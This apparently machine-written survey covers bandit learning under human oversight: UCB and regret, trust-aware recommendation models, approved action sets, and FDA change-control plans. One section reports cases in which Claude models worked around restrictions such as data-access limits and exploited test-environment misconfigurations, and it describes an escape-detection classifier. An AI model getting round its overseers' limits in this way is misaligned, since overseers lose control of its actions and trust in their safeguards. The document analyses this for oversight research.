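# Trust Sets and Own Policies: Bandit Models of Learning Agents Under Human Oversight

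## Bandit learners, overseers and implementers

A multi-armed bandit is a model of repeated choice among options whose average payoffs are initially unknown. In each round, an algorithm picks one option, receives a reward that depends partly on chance, and takes the result into account in later rounds. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines that look identical but pay out at different rates can find the best one only by playing them. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, lists uses that include choosing news headlines, setting prices, routing internet traffic and assigning medical treatments.

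Most of the theory assumes that the algorithm's choices are always carried out. Cai and Zhang (2024), in *Minimax-optimal trust-aware multi-armed bandits*, object that people often depart from an algorithm's recommendations, depending on how much they trust it. In other settings the algorithm acts on its own, but someone has ruled out some of its options in advance. In both cases the algorithm has to learn which options are good with less freedom to try them than the standard theory assumes.

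Thompson posed the bandit problem in 1933 with clinical trials in mind, and Robbins gave it its modern form in 1952 (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*). Part of the attraction was ethical, because a bandit algorithm shifts later patients towards treatments that have worked, while a conventional trial keeps assigning patients at random even when one treatment is doing badly. Doctors were slow to accept this approach. In *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, an account of five decades spent promoting such designs, the statistician Berry (2025) recalls strong disagreement from clinical researchers early on and describes fifteen actual trials with designs inspired by bandit problems.

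### Arms, rewards and regret

Suppose a clinic can treat an illness with any of four protocols. Patients arrive one at a time, and each receives one protocol. The reward is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise, so a protocol's mean reward is the fraction of its patients who recover. Protocol A, which the clinician habitually uses, has a mean reward of 0.5. B has a mean of 0.6, C has a mean of 0.9, and D, which is harmful, has a mean of 0.2. The learner is the algorithm that chooses or recommends a protocol, and it does not know these means at the start.

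In bandit terminology, each protocol is an arm, each patient is a round, and the number of rounds is the horizon, H. The bandit is "stochastic" when each arm's rewards are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. After each round, the learner sees only the outcome of the protocol the patient received and learns nothing about the other three. This restriction, known as bandit feedback, makes the problem hard because a learner that always picks A will never collect evidence that C is better.

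The learner has to divide its rounds between exploration, which means trying arms to gain information, and exploitation, which means using the arm that looks best so far. Berry illustrates the value of exploration with two treatments, four patients, and no prior reason to favour either treatment. Suppose the first treatment succeeds on patient one and fails on patient two. Both treatments now have an expected success rate of one half, but the best plan gives patient three the untried treatment, because its result can still improve the choice for patient four. Following the best plan from the start gives an expected success rate of 5/9 over the four patients, compared with 1/2 for any plan that ignores earlier results.

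Regret measures how well a learner handles this trade-off. It compares the learner's choices with the best arm, played in every round:

Regret(H) = sum over rounds h = 1, …, H of ( r(best) − r(aₕ) )

Here r(a) is the mean reward of arm a, and aₕ is the arm played in round h. The formula uses mean rewards, so a lucky recovery on a bad protocol does not reduce regret. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, also give an equivalent form that is often easier to use. Write Δ(a) for the gap between the best arm's mean and the mean of arm a, and N(a) for the number of times arm a gets played. Then

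Regret(H) = sum over arms of Δ(a) × N(a).

In the clinic, C is the best arm, and the gaps are 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.7 for D. Giving A to 1,000 patients leads to 400 fewer expected recoveries than giving them C, and splitting them evenly among the four protocols leads to 350 fewer. Both figures depend on the comparator, which here is the best of all the arms, whether or not it is permitted.

Some regret is unavoidable because the learner starts in ignorance, but how fast it grows with the horizon H matters. Under the even split, regret grows in proportion to H, and patient 100,000 can expect no better result than patient 1. If regret grows more slowly than H ("sublinearly"), the average loss per patient shrinks towards zero, and in the long run the learner performs about as well as if it had known C's identity from the first day. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016)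 describes an agent whose regret does not grow sublinearly as failing to learn.

### The upper confidence bound rule

The best-known way to achieve sublinear regret is the upper confidence bound rule, or UCB. For each arm it computes an optimistic estimate, and it plays the arm with the highest one. In the version that Slivkins uses, for rewards between 0 and 1, the estimate is

UCB(a) = average reward of a so far + √( 2 ln H / n(a) )

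where n(a) is the number of times arm a has come up so far and ln is the natural logarithm. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. Its size comes from a standard inequality on sample averages: after a given number of tries, the average misses the true mean by more than the bonus with probability at most 2/H⁴. An arm can therefore score high because it has paid well or because there is little data on it.

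Take H = 1,000, so that 2 ln H is about 13.8, and suppose that 140 patients have produced the following record.

| Protocol | Patients | Recovered | Average | Bonus | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| B | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 1.28 |
| C | 80 | 72 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 1.32 |
| D | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 1.18 | 1.38 |

Patient 141 gets D, although only two of the ten patients on D have recovered, compared with 72 of the 80 on C. By the rule's cautious calculation, ten patients are too few to exclude the possibility that D is excellent. If patient 141 does not recover, D's score drops to about 1.30 and the next patient gets A. Scores above 1 look odd because no mean can exceed 1, and Cai and Zhang cap theirs at 1. With that cap, all four protocols would tie here, and breaking ties at random would still give patient 141 D one time in four.

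The rule also plays each of the K arms once in the first K rounds because, as Chen and colleagues note, an arm without data has an infinite bonus. Textbook versions make this an explicit first step. For instance, the algorithm in Seldin's (2025) lecture notes, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, begins with "Play each action once". It then uses a slightly different bonus, √( 3 ln t / 2n ), which depends on the current round t and so does not require knowing the horizon. Under either variant, one of the first four patients in the clinic receives the harmful protocol.

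As long as each arm's average stays within its bonus of the true mean, an arm's score is at most its true mean plus twice its bonus, and the best arm's score is at least the best mean. UCB can therefore play a worse arm only while its gap Δ is no larger than twice its bonus, which limits that arm to about 8 ln H / Δ² plays. For D the limit is 113 patients out of 1,000, but the actual number should be well below this. A rough calculation that holds every average at its true mean gives D about 20 patients, A about 50, B about 75 and C the remaining 855 or so. Regret is then about 57 recoveries, far below the 400 lost by staying with A. With 10,000 patients, the same calculation gives a regret of about 108, so regret less than doubles when the number of patients grows tenfold, and the loss per patient falls from 0.057 to 0.011.

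The clinic is a fairly easy case because its gaps are wide. Narrow gaps take much longer to detect, but each mistake then adds less regret. Slivkins balances these two effects to get a guarantee that holds whatever the means are. The argument splits the arms at a threshold gap ε. Arms with gaps below ε add at most εH regret in total. Each arm with a wider gap adds at most its gap times its ceiling on plays. That product is less than 8 ln H / ε, and there are at most K such arms. The two contributions are of the same size when ε is near √( K ln H / H ), which makes the total regret of order √( K H ln H ).

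This is the usual square-root rate, and it is close to the best possible. Every algorithm has regret at least of order √(KH) for some sets of means, and refinements of UCB remove the remaining logarithm. Cruder ways of exploring do worse. For example, trying all arms equally for a fixed period and then committing to the one that looks best gives regret of order H^(2/3), because the amount of exploration does not depend on the early results.

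A sublinear regret bound limits total regret, but not who bears the losses from exploration or how bad any single round may be. An algorithm can put twenty patients on D and still satisfy an excellent regret bound. Wu and colleagues describe the same worry in a commercial setting, where a manager likes the long-run promise of bandit algorithms but has heard that they experiment "wildly" at first and cannot afford the early losses.

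### Who recommends, who acts and who permits

When people restrict or carry out an algorithm's choices, there are three roles. The learner, which Cai and Zhang call the policy-maker, chooses or recommends arms. The implementer is the person who carries out the recommendation or does something else. The overseer is the person or body that decides which actions the learner may take. One person can be both implementer and overseer, but treating the roles separately is helpful because they limit the learner in different ways.

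In an advisory arrangement, the learner recommends and a person acts. Hotta, Kytö and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Glucose Management With AI*, tested a bandit that suggests a maximum number of grams of carbohydrate for a meal and how many minutes to walk afterwards. Someone told to stop at 60 grams may well eat 70, so the algorithm first predicts what the user will do in response to each suggestion, then predicts the effect on blood glucose. In a trial with six healthy participants, glucose responses improved by 23% on average compared with random suggestions. In *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026), which deals with advice such as "seek shade for 10 minutes", the model assumes that users who trust the system more are more likely to follow its advice.

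In Cai and Zhang's model of this arrangement, the implementer follows the learner's recommendation with probability equal to her current trust level. Otherwise she follows her own policy, which is what she would have done without the recommendation. Her trust rises when the learner recommends an arm from her trust set and falls when it recommends any other arm. The learner cannot observe her trust set, but it does observe which arm she plays and the reward that follows. If it recommends C and she gives the patient A instead, it gains a data point about A.

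Software agents mostly work under a permission arrangement, in which the learner acts directly within limits set by an overseer. Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, for example, currently has three kinds of rule. Allow rules let the agent use a tool without asking, ask rules require confirmation each time, and deny rules block the action. A broad deny rule overrides any narrower allow rule for the same command. The surrounding software enforces these rules, so instructions to the language model can change what it attempts but not what it is allowed to do. The overseer does not have to judge each step in person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a setting in which an automated check reviews the agent's actions, allows safe ones and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another route.

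The approved set is the set of actions an overseer permits. Its boundary is exact in theory, but real rules only approximate it. For example, a Claude Code rule that refuses commands beginning with "git push", which uploads code to a shared server, does not block the same command written in another form.

The clinic can run under either arrangement. In the advisory one, the learner recommends a protocol for each patient and the clinician decides, with A as her own policy and A and B as her trust set. In the permission one, the learner assigns protocols itself, and the hospital, as overseer, has approved only A and B. The trust set and the approved set are easy to confuse because they have the same members, but they restrict the use of C differently. The advisory learner can recommend C, and some patients may receive it if the clinician's trust is high enough at that moment, but recommending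 C makes her less likely to follow the next recommendation. A learner bound by the hospital's approval cannot give C to anyone, however much the clinician trusts the learner, so it gathers no data on C.

The two sets can also change independently. If the hospital approved C tomorrow because of a trial elsewhere, the clinician might keep distrusting it for years, and every recommendation of C would still reduce her trust in the learner. The example is also harder for the learner than the model it borrows from. Cai and Zhang assume that the trust set always contains a best arm, so the goals of earning trust and finding the best treatment are aligned. Here the best and worst protocols are both outside the two sets, and the learner starts with no data to tell them apart.

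## Why a learner may be confined to approved actions

A hospital that approves only A and B gives up any chance that its learner will discover C. The case for accepting that loss rests on four premises:

1. A learner has to try actions whose effects it does not know.
2. Some of those effects are permanent, or do not show up in the reward that the learner measures.
3. The overseer knows something about which actions have such effects.
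4. Nobody can rely on the learner to allow for these effects by itself.

If all four hold, the learner should stay within an approved set until there is enough evidence to widen it. This conclusion doesn't depend on whether the unapproved actions are good, so it applies even to C, the clinic's best protocol. The learner should not try unapproved actions itself to find out how good they are.

### Learning without trying

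The first premise needs a defence, because an algorithm can learn from records of what other people did as well as from its own trials. UCB plays every arm at least once, but a hospital with ten years of records on C has much less need to let its algorithm experiment with C.

Records help only with actions that somebody has already taken, and they tend to be scarcest for the actions people have been most cautious about. A clinician who has always used A leaves a thousand records of A and none of C. Simulators have a related limit, because a learner can find the effects of C in one only if someone has built them in. So the premise holds for actions that are new, or new in the setting at hand, and most disputes about approval concern such actions.

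### Harm that later rounds cannot repair

Liaw and Plaut (2026) point out in *Learning When Not to Learn* that UCB-style optimism assumes later gains can make up for early mistakes. They call a mistake a "catastrophe" if later gains cannot make up for it. A self-driving car, for instance, cannot compensate for a fatal crash by driving more safely afterwards.

Most bandit theory makes the assumption by requiring rewards to be bounded. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, one bad choice loses at most 1, and giving D to twenty patients loses at most twenty recoveries. Without a lower bound, a single trial can lose more than all the remaining rounds can gain, and Liaw and Plaut prove that an algorithm that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret.

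The clinic's reward has a different defect, which is that it counts only recoveries, so a patient who dies is scored the same as one who stays ill for another week. Suppose D also causes permanent kidney damage in one patient in twenty, whether or not the patient recovers. More data of the same kind can make the learner's estimate of D's recovery rate extremely accurate, but the estimate still won't reflect the kidney damage.

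The obvious way to address harm is to include it in the reward. Liaw and Plaut describe two main approaches in research on safe exploration. One imposes a constraint in addition to the reward. The other treats reward as the only objective and penalizes disasters so heavily that an agent cannot score well if it causes one. A penalty lets the learner weigh each risk against the benefit, whereas a ban treats slight and grave risks alike. It also means that nobody has to list forbidden actions.

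Even if the hospital subtracts 10 from the reward for each case of kidney damage, the learner finds out too late that D causes it. The learner can only find out by damaging someone's kidneys. On average, the first case comes with the twentieth patient on D.

The penalty also makes UCB explore more. Rewards now run from −10 to 1, a span of 11 instead of 1, and the uncertainty bonus has to grow in proportion to keep its guarantee. D's gap grows as well, from 0.7 to 1.2, but not by enough to compensate. The ceiling on D's plays was 113 patients out of 1,000. It becomes

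8 × 11² × ln 1,000 / 1.2² ≈ 4,600,

which is no ceiling at all. A more refined rule that tracks how variable the rewards are could do better, but no rule can respond to a penalty before somebody suffers the harm.

To avoid this, someone would have to attach the penalty to the choice of D itself, in advance. If the learner caps its scores at 1, a penalty above 1 keeps D's score below zero, and the learner never picks it. But such a penalty has the same effect as a ban, and setting it takes the same knowledge as banning D outright. A penalty can therefore replace a ban where the harm is moderate, shows up quickly and happens often enough to learn from, but it is a poor substitute where the harm is rare, delayed or irreversible.

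### What the overseer has to know

Some information has to come from outside the learner. Liaw and Plaut illustrate this with the "Heaven or Hell problem", in which one of two actions has unlimited benefit, the other does unlimited harm, and nothing indicates which is which, so no algorithm can do better than guess. An overseer's approval is one way to supply the missing information. If the overseer knows the exact safety limit, the learner has nothing left to discover about safety, though Liaw and Plaut caution that such full knowledge may not exist in practice.

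Real overseers may fall far short of it. A hospital committee might ban what is unfamiliar rather than what is dangerous, or copy its list from another hospital. A rough calculation shows how good its knowledge has to be. Suppose that a learner with a free hand would take one disastrous action once, at a cost equivalent to L recoveries. It would also find an action that beats the best approved one by 0.3 per patient, which is worth about 300 recoveries over 1,000 patients. If the ban covers the disastrous action with probability s and the better action with probability m, it pays when

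s × L > m × 300.

An overseer who decides each ban by tossing a coin has s = m = 0.5, so her bans do more good than harm only if the disaster is worse than losing 300 recoveries. If she bans the disastrous action nine times in ten and the better one three times in ten, the threshold falls to 100 recoveries.

The overseer's knowledge can therefore be useful even when it is quite imperfect. But if L is large enough, the same formula justifies even the coin-tosser's bans. An argument based only on how terrible the disaster would be could thus justify arbitrary bans, so the overseer should be able to give some reason for thinking that this action, rather than another, might cause it. With a longer horizon of 10,000 patients, the better action is worth 3,000 recoveries and both thresholds rise tenfold, so a ban that makes sense for a short trial may be a bad permanent rule.

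Confining a learner to approved actions can also fail when the learner knows about a danger and the overseer does not. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot whose sensors detect a failing shelf bracket that its human operator cannot see. If the dangerous grasp is on the operator's list of approved actions, the list gives no protection. The premise about the overseer's knowledge therefore needs checking for each overseer and each class of action, since authority to approve actions is not evidence of that knowledge.

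### Whether a better learner would need the limit

Confining a learner to approved actions may be only a stopgap for bad learners. A learner that shared the overseer's aims and recognized its own uncertainty would hold back from dangerous actions without any ban. For example, suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the overseer can tell which but the learner cannot. Going ahead has an expected value of 2. Letting the overseer decide has an expected value of 6, because she stops the action whenever it would do harm.

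Tong builds on two models of this kind of situation. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an AI system and a human share the same reward, but the system does not know the reward and has to learn it from their interaction. The Off-Switch Game concerns a single decision about whether to defer to the human.

This kind of deference depends on the learner's doubts. If the learner puts the chance of harm at 0.05, asking is worth only 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and the learner does better to act alone if asking carries a penalty greater than that. Acting alone would be a serious mistake if the true chance were 0.4. The learner also needs a reason to expect that asking will change the outcome. In Tong's example, the robot can only go ahead or ask. It knows the grasp is dangerous and shares the operator's aims, but it does not ask because the operator would let the grasp proceed based on her own estimate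 of the risk.

An overseer also has to judge how good the learner is before relying on its restraint. Most of her evidence will come from how it behaves with familiar actions, but she is concerned about unfamiliar ones.

Recent experience with language models supports caution. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models worked around restrictions, including limits on access to data. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

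Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another safeguard, a classifier that monitors for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The same account reports that models had used configuration errors in test environments, without compromising any system outside them.

These examples do not establish how often a model will respect a given limit, and language models are much more complicated than bandit algorithms. But the fourth premise is only that the overseer cannot rely on the learner, and the examples are relevant evidence for that. They also expose an unstated assumption in the argument for confinement, that the limit holds. An overseer whose ban the learner can get round may be worse off than one with no ban, because she will believe she is protected and relax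 other precautions.

Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* addresses this problem by setting behavioural boundaries for the company's in-house models (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). Microsoft published the draft on 14 September 2026 (Gibson, 2026), and it is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The code requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*).

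In bandit terms, a learner under this rule picks the best action inside the approved set, however poor, even when an action outside it would earn more reward. If the learner honestly reports that it could not do the job with A and B, the overseer has a reason to reconsider the set. She would not have that reason if the learner secretly used an unapproved action to get the result, because the set would seem adequate. THE Journal also reported that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence so far that the rule produces the behaviour it describes.

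### How an approved set can widen

Even a well-enforced ban blocks the evidence that would show it to be wrong. If the hospital approves D by mistake, patients on D do badly and the learner soon finds out. If it bans C by mistake, no patient receives C, so the records contain no evidence of the mistake. In Liaw and Plaut's model, too, an agent that abstains learns nothing about what would have happened if it had acted. An overseer who makes both mistakes equally often will therefore tend to end up with too small a set of approved actions, because only the mistaken approvals get corrected.

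Evidence about C has to come from outside the learner's ordinary rounds. Another hospital might run a trial, or this one might run a small trial in which a doctor watches every patient. The number of patients needed depends on the question, but a few dozen on each protocol would usually be enough to tell C's recovery rate of 0.9 from B's 0.6.

Ruling out a rare harm takes longer. Suppose the hospital wants to be 95% confident that C causes kidney damage in fewer than one patient in 100. If the true rate were exactly one in 100, the probability of seeing no case among n patients would be 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. For a limit of one in 1,000, the hospital would need about 3,000 patients without a case. So for a long period, the hospital may have convincing evidence that C works but not that it is safe. A learner that looks only at recoveries would switch to C early in that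 period if allowed.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for widening limits in advance. Manufacturers must generally make a new submission before changing a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI software, which improves through repeated retraining. A law of December 2022 therefore allows "predetermined change control plans", and the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what they should contain. The manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, describes how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. It must set the criteria for passing the tests beforehand. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission. The current edition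 (2025) keeps this three-part structure.

Here the approved set consists of changes to the software rather than treatments for patients, but the same reasoning applies. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Retraining on new data from the same patient population may qualify, but a change that takes the device outside its intended use does not. The agency expects that it could seldom judge in advance whether a device would stay safe for a new medical indication. Final test data should be independent of the training data and should generally come from different sites.

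The guidance also covers devices that update themselves automatically. For these the FDA suggests "boundaries or guardrails that define the range of automatic updates".

*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that some modifications to an authorised device still require a new submission. Under the FDA guidance, these include most significant changes outside the plan and generally any change to the plan itself. Even if a device performs well within its limits, the agency has to review the case for wider limits before the manufacturer can adopt them.

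A hospital could use this method for C by announcing that C will join the approved set once 300 closely supervised patients have received it without a case of kidney damage. This would largely answer the complaint that bans perpetuate themselves, since everyone would know what evidence could end the ban and who would collect it. The plan would not cover a protocol that nobody had thought of when the hospital wrote it.

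### Harm, answerability and cooperation

An organisation may require approval to prevent harm, to ensure that someone answers for what a system does, or to gain the cooperation of the people who have to act on its advice. The right approval rule depends on which of these purposes it serves.

If the hospital's purpose is to prevent harm, it should add C as soon as the trial evidence passes its threshold, no matter who ran the trial. It should also remove A if A turns out to be dangerous, however long its clinicians have used it.

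Besides evidence, answerability requires that an identifiable person or body accept the set in advance and that others be able to reconstruct later what was in it. C therefore stays out until that person or body adds it, even if everybody already agrees that it is safe. An algorithm that recalculated the safe set after every patient might be excellent at preventing harm and still fail to provide answerability, because nobody would have decided what the set contained on the day something went wrong.

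Much of the FDA guidance helps investigators find out who changed what, although record-keeping may not make any particular update safer. Each change plan has a title and version number, which the agency cites in its authorisation letter, and manufacturers must document the changes they make. They should also state on the labelling that the device uses machine learning and that updates may alter its performance. The guidance is not binding, but departing from an authorised plan generally puts the device in breach of federal law, and the agency can seek seizure or an injunction.

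If the aim is to keep the clinician's cooperation, the restriction should depend on whether the clinician will accept C, whatever the trial found. A hard ban is usually wrong in this case, because C may be good enough to recommend despite the loss of trust. The appropriate set also varies from person to person. Two clinicians in the same hospital might accept different protocols, even though the risk to their patients is the same and a single official list would make accountability easier. Authorising a device cannot make a doctor or a patient trust it, though the FDA does mention a 2020 meeting at which a patient committee advised it on how to foster trust in AI devices.

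Overseers do not always say why they ban an action, and the ban can persist because the learner's designers address the wrong concern. If the hospital says it bans C for safety when the real obstacle is that clinicians dislike C, the designers will collect safety data. The ban could then remain even after they present data on 3,000 patients with no cases of kidney damage.

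## Trust sets and own policies defined

A hospital that restricts its learner so that a clinician will keep cooperating needs some idea of how she gains and loses trust in the learner's advice. Cai and Zhang's model gives an exact rule for how that trust changes.

### The follow rule and the trust rule

In the model, as described earlier, the implementer follows each recommendation with probability t, her current trust level, and otherwise acts on her own policy. That policy can be a fixed habit, such as "always A", or a random choice among several arms, and it may vary from round to round. The trust level is a ratio of two counts:

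t = α / (α + β)

Both counts start at 1, so t starts at 0.5. α grows by 1 each time the learner recommends an arm from the trust set, and β grows by 1 each time it recommends any other arm. The trust level is therefore close to the share of past recommendations that came from the trust set. It has the same form as Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event after s occurrences in n trials as (s + 1)/(n + 2). Cai and Zhang start both counts at 1 for simplicity and note that their results extend to other positive starting values.

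In the clinic, the clinician's trust set is A and B, and her own policy is A. After eight recommendations of A or B and two of C or D, α is 9, β is 3, and t is 9/12 = 0.75. If all ten recommendations had been C or D, t would be 1/12, or about 0.08. The learner would then need 32 consecutive recommendations of A or B to raise her trust to 0.75, since (1 + 32)/(12 + 32) = 33/44.

The ratio determines how far each recommendation moves t. With n = α + β, a recommendation from the trust set raises t by (1 − t)/(n + 1), and any other recommendation lowers it by t/(n + 1). At t = 0.75 and n = 12, a recommendation of C lowers t by 0.058, while a recommendation of A raises it by only 0.019. At t = 1/12 with the same n, the increase is 0.071 and the decrease is 0.006. Steps also shrink as the record grows, so after 1,000 rounds no single recommendation can move her trust by more than 0.001.

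The trust set affects only later rounds, so at t = 0.75 the clinician is as likely to follow a recommendation of D as one of A. Her trust changes whether or not she follows the recommendation. If the learner recommends C for the first patient, she gives C with probability 0.5 and A otherwise, so the patient's chance of recovery is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. Her trust then drops to 1/3 whichever treatment she gives.

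### What the learner sees

The learner observes the arm played, its reward, and whether the implementer followed the recommendation. It never observes her trust level, trust set or own policy.

The model assumes the learner knows whether the clinician followed its recommendation, which is a stronger assumption than it looks. If the learner recommends A and the clinician gives A, no one can tell from the treatment record whether she took the advice or would have given A anyway, but the model treats these as different events. A hospital that wanted to apply the model would have to ask her, or have her record her own choice before she saw the recommendation.

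The hidden trust set is a bigger obstacle than the hidden trust level. The learner knows what it has recommended, so it could calculate the trust level t exactly if it also knew the trust set and the starting counts. With four protocols there are only 16 possible trust sets, and the learner can gradually infer which is likely from the recommendations she follows and refuses. It sees her own policy only when she refuses, so a learner she trusts completely learns nothing about that policy.

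### The assumption that she trusts a best arm

Cai and Zhang's Assumption 1 is that the trust set contains at least one optimal arm, meaning an arm with the highest mean reward. If only one arm is optimal, the implementer must trust it.

The clinic example violates the assumption because C is the only optimal protocol and the clinician does not trust it. The assumption would hold if she added C to her trust set, or if C's true recovery rate were no higher than B's. It would also hold if her trust set were C and D, because a trust set may include harmful arms. The assumption does not require a good own policy either, so it would hold even if she trusted C but gave everyone A whenever she ignored the advice.

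Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on what a trust set represents. Cai and Zhang suggest that it may consist of the arms that the implementer, with her limited knowledge, initially thinks could be optimal, so that any other recommendation challenges her preconceptions. On this reading, Assumption 1 means that her shortlist includes the optimal arm. This is plausible for an experienced doctor choosing among ten familiar drugs, and the learner can still help by finding the best of the ten. It is much less plausible when a treatment is new to her, yet the learner would be most valuable if it could show her that she had wrongly dismissed an option. The regret guarantees depend on the assumption, and a later section discusses what happens to them without it.

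### A trusted arm and an approved arm

No patient can receive C while the hospital approves only A and B. If A and B instead form a trust set, the number of patients who receive C depends on what else the learner recommends and in what order.

Suppose the learner makes 500 recommendations of A and 500 of C. The clinician's final trust level is 0.5 whatever the order, because only the counts matter. But the number of patients who can expect to receive C varies widely:

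| Order of recommendations | Patients who receive C |
|---|---|
| C for the first 500, then A | about 6 |
| A and C in turn | about 250 |
| A for the first 500, then C | about 346 |

If the learner starts by recommending C, at most a handful of patients receive it before the clinician's trust collapses. If the learner starts with A, it builds trust that it can later use up by recommending C. The learner can therefore trade current recommendations for later influence, which is impossible under an approved set.

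In the model, the clinician's trust set is fixed. She would not come to trust C even if the hospital approved it or a thousand patients recovered on it.

### Whether trust follows recommendations or results

The last point is the model's most serious omission. The update rule does not include rewards, so if the learner recommends C, the clinician uses it and the patient recovers, the clinician's trust falls by the same amount as if the patient had got worse.

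Cai and Zhang say that experiments with human subjects motivated the rule, citing Guo and Yang's *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020). That paper analysed records of 39 people who each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance mission. Participants steered four drones with a joystick while also checking images for threats, and could see the display for only one task at a time. The drones alerted them to threats, with reliability set at 70%, 80% or 90%. After every trial, participants rated their trust in the drones.

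Guo and Yang's model uses the same ratio, α/(α + β), but updates it according to the drones' results. α grows by a weight w_s when the drones are right, and β grows by a weight w_f when they are wrong. Each person has their own weights, and for most people w_f was larger. To test the model, Guo and Yang predicted each participant's ratings from the other 38 participants' data, together with that participant's own first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models they had adapted to the same data. The model fitted some participants badly, either because their trust swung widely or, for four of them, because it stayed near zero almost throughout.

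Cai and Zhang's rule is this model with both weights set to 1 and "the machine was right" replaced by "the recommended arm is in the trust set". The experiment supports the ratio but did not test the replacement, and the replacement makes a large difference in the clinic. In one example, the learner recommends the same protocol to every patient, and the clinician sees how each recommendation turns out. With Guo and Yang's illustrative weights, w_s = 20 and w_f = 50, her trust settles at the following levels.

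| Protocol | Recovery rate | Long-run trust, trust-set rule | Long-run trust, results rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.9 | 0 | 0.78 |
| D | 0.2 | 0 | 0.09 |

The rules roughly match on D and differ on everything else. The learner can earn trust under the results rule by recommending C, but under the trust-set rule it can earn trust only by recommending treatments she already favours.

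A newer experiment with experts also suggests that trust depends on results. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) asked 50 licensed US pharmacists to check whether the pills in a vial matched a prescription. An AI system helped them in two blocks of 100 trials. The researchers chose images that lowered its accuracy from 98.5% to about 79%, so that the pharmacists would see enough errors. After each of these trials, the pharmacists learned whether the AI had been right and rated their trust in it from 0 to 100. A correct output changed trust by 2.98 points on average, and a wrong one by 15.80. Both changes became smaller with repetition, as Cai and Zhang's rule also implies. But the rule can make a loss more than five times as large as a gain only when trust is above about 0.84.

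In one block, the AI intervened only if it disagreed with the pharmacist's first decision. This comes closer to testing the idea of a trust set, because the advice contradicts something she already believes. Whether the AI was right affected trust far more than whether it agreed with her. Averaged over the figures Kim and colleagues report, trust rose by about 1.8 points when the AI was right and agreed with the pharmacist, and by about 1.4 points when it was right and contradicted her. When the AI was wrong, trust fell by about 11 points after agreement and about 10 after contradiction.

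These averages are rough because only 51 trials had the AI and the pharmacist wrong together, and the pharmacists' own answers determined which trials fell into which group. Kim and colleagues therefore treat such comparisons as exploratory. They also found one situation in which contradicting the pharmacist seemed to reduce trust more than agreeing with her. Trust dropped by about 18 points when the AI wrongly challenged a pharmacist who had accepted a correctly filled vial, compared with about 11 when it agreed with a pharmacist who had mistakenly rejected one.

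The pharmacists found out at once whether the AI was right, but a clinician learns very little from a single recovery about whether C was the right choice. If results are slow or hard to interpret, she may have to judge the advice by how sensible it looks. There is some evidence that clinicians do this. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, showed 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 fictional cases each, ten with correct AI recommendations and eleven with deliberately wrong ones. Before learning which were which, participants rated the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale. The correct and wrong recommendations were for different cases, so the cases may explain part of the gap.

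The same experiment casts doubt on using one number both for trust and for the probability of following. Participants accepted about 84% of the correct recommendations and half of the wrong ones, though they trusted the wrong ones less on average. Whether they followed thus varied with the recommendation, while Cai and Zhang's implementer is equally likely to follow a recommendation of any arm in a given round. Trust does seem to have some influence on following. In an online deepfake-detection experiment, *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025) found that participants' trust, based on how able they expected the AI to be, affected their willingness to agree with it.

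Other modellers have made trust depend on benefits. *Do You Trust the Process?* (Balepur, Pei and Sundaram, 2025) simulates communities in which residents accept a service with probability equal to their trust in the organisation that provides it. Trust then moves a fixed fraction of the way towards a weighted average of the benefit the resident has received and the fairness of the distribution among her neighbours. Since the fraction never shrinks, a long good record protects trust less than it would under Cai and Zhang's rule. The simulation involved no human subjects, so it provides no evidence that people's trust changes this way.

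The experiments support modeling trust as a level that carries over from round to round and stabilizes with experience. They count against a rule that ignores results, at least where people see the results quickly. None of them identified a person's trust set beforehand and then tested whether recommendations outside it lowered her trust. They also used machines of constant ability, a limitation Guo and Yang point out in their own model. A bandit learner tries bad arms early and improves later, so people may judge it differently, especially if they know it is experimenting.

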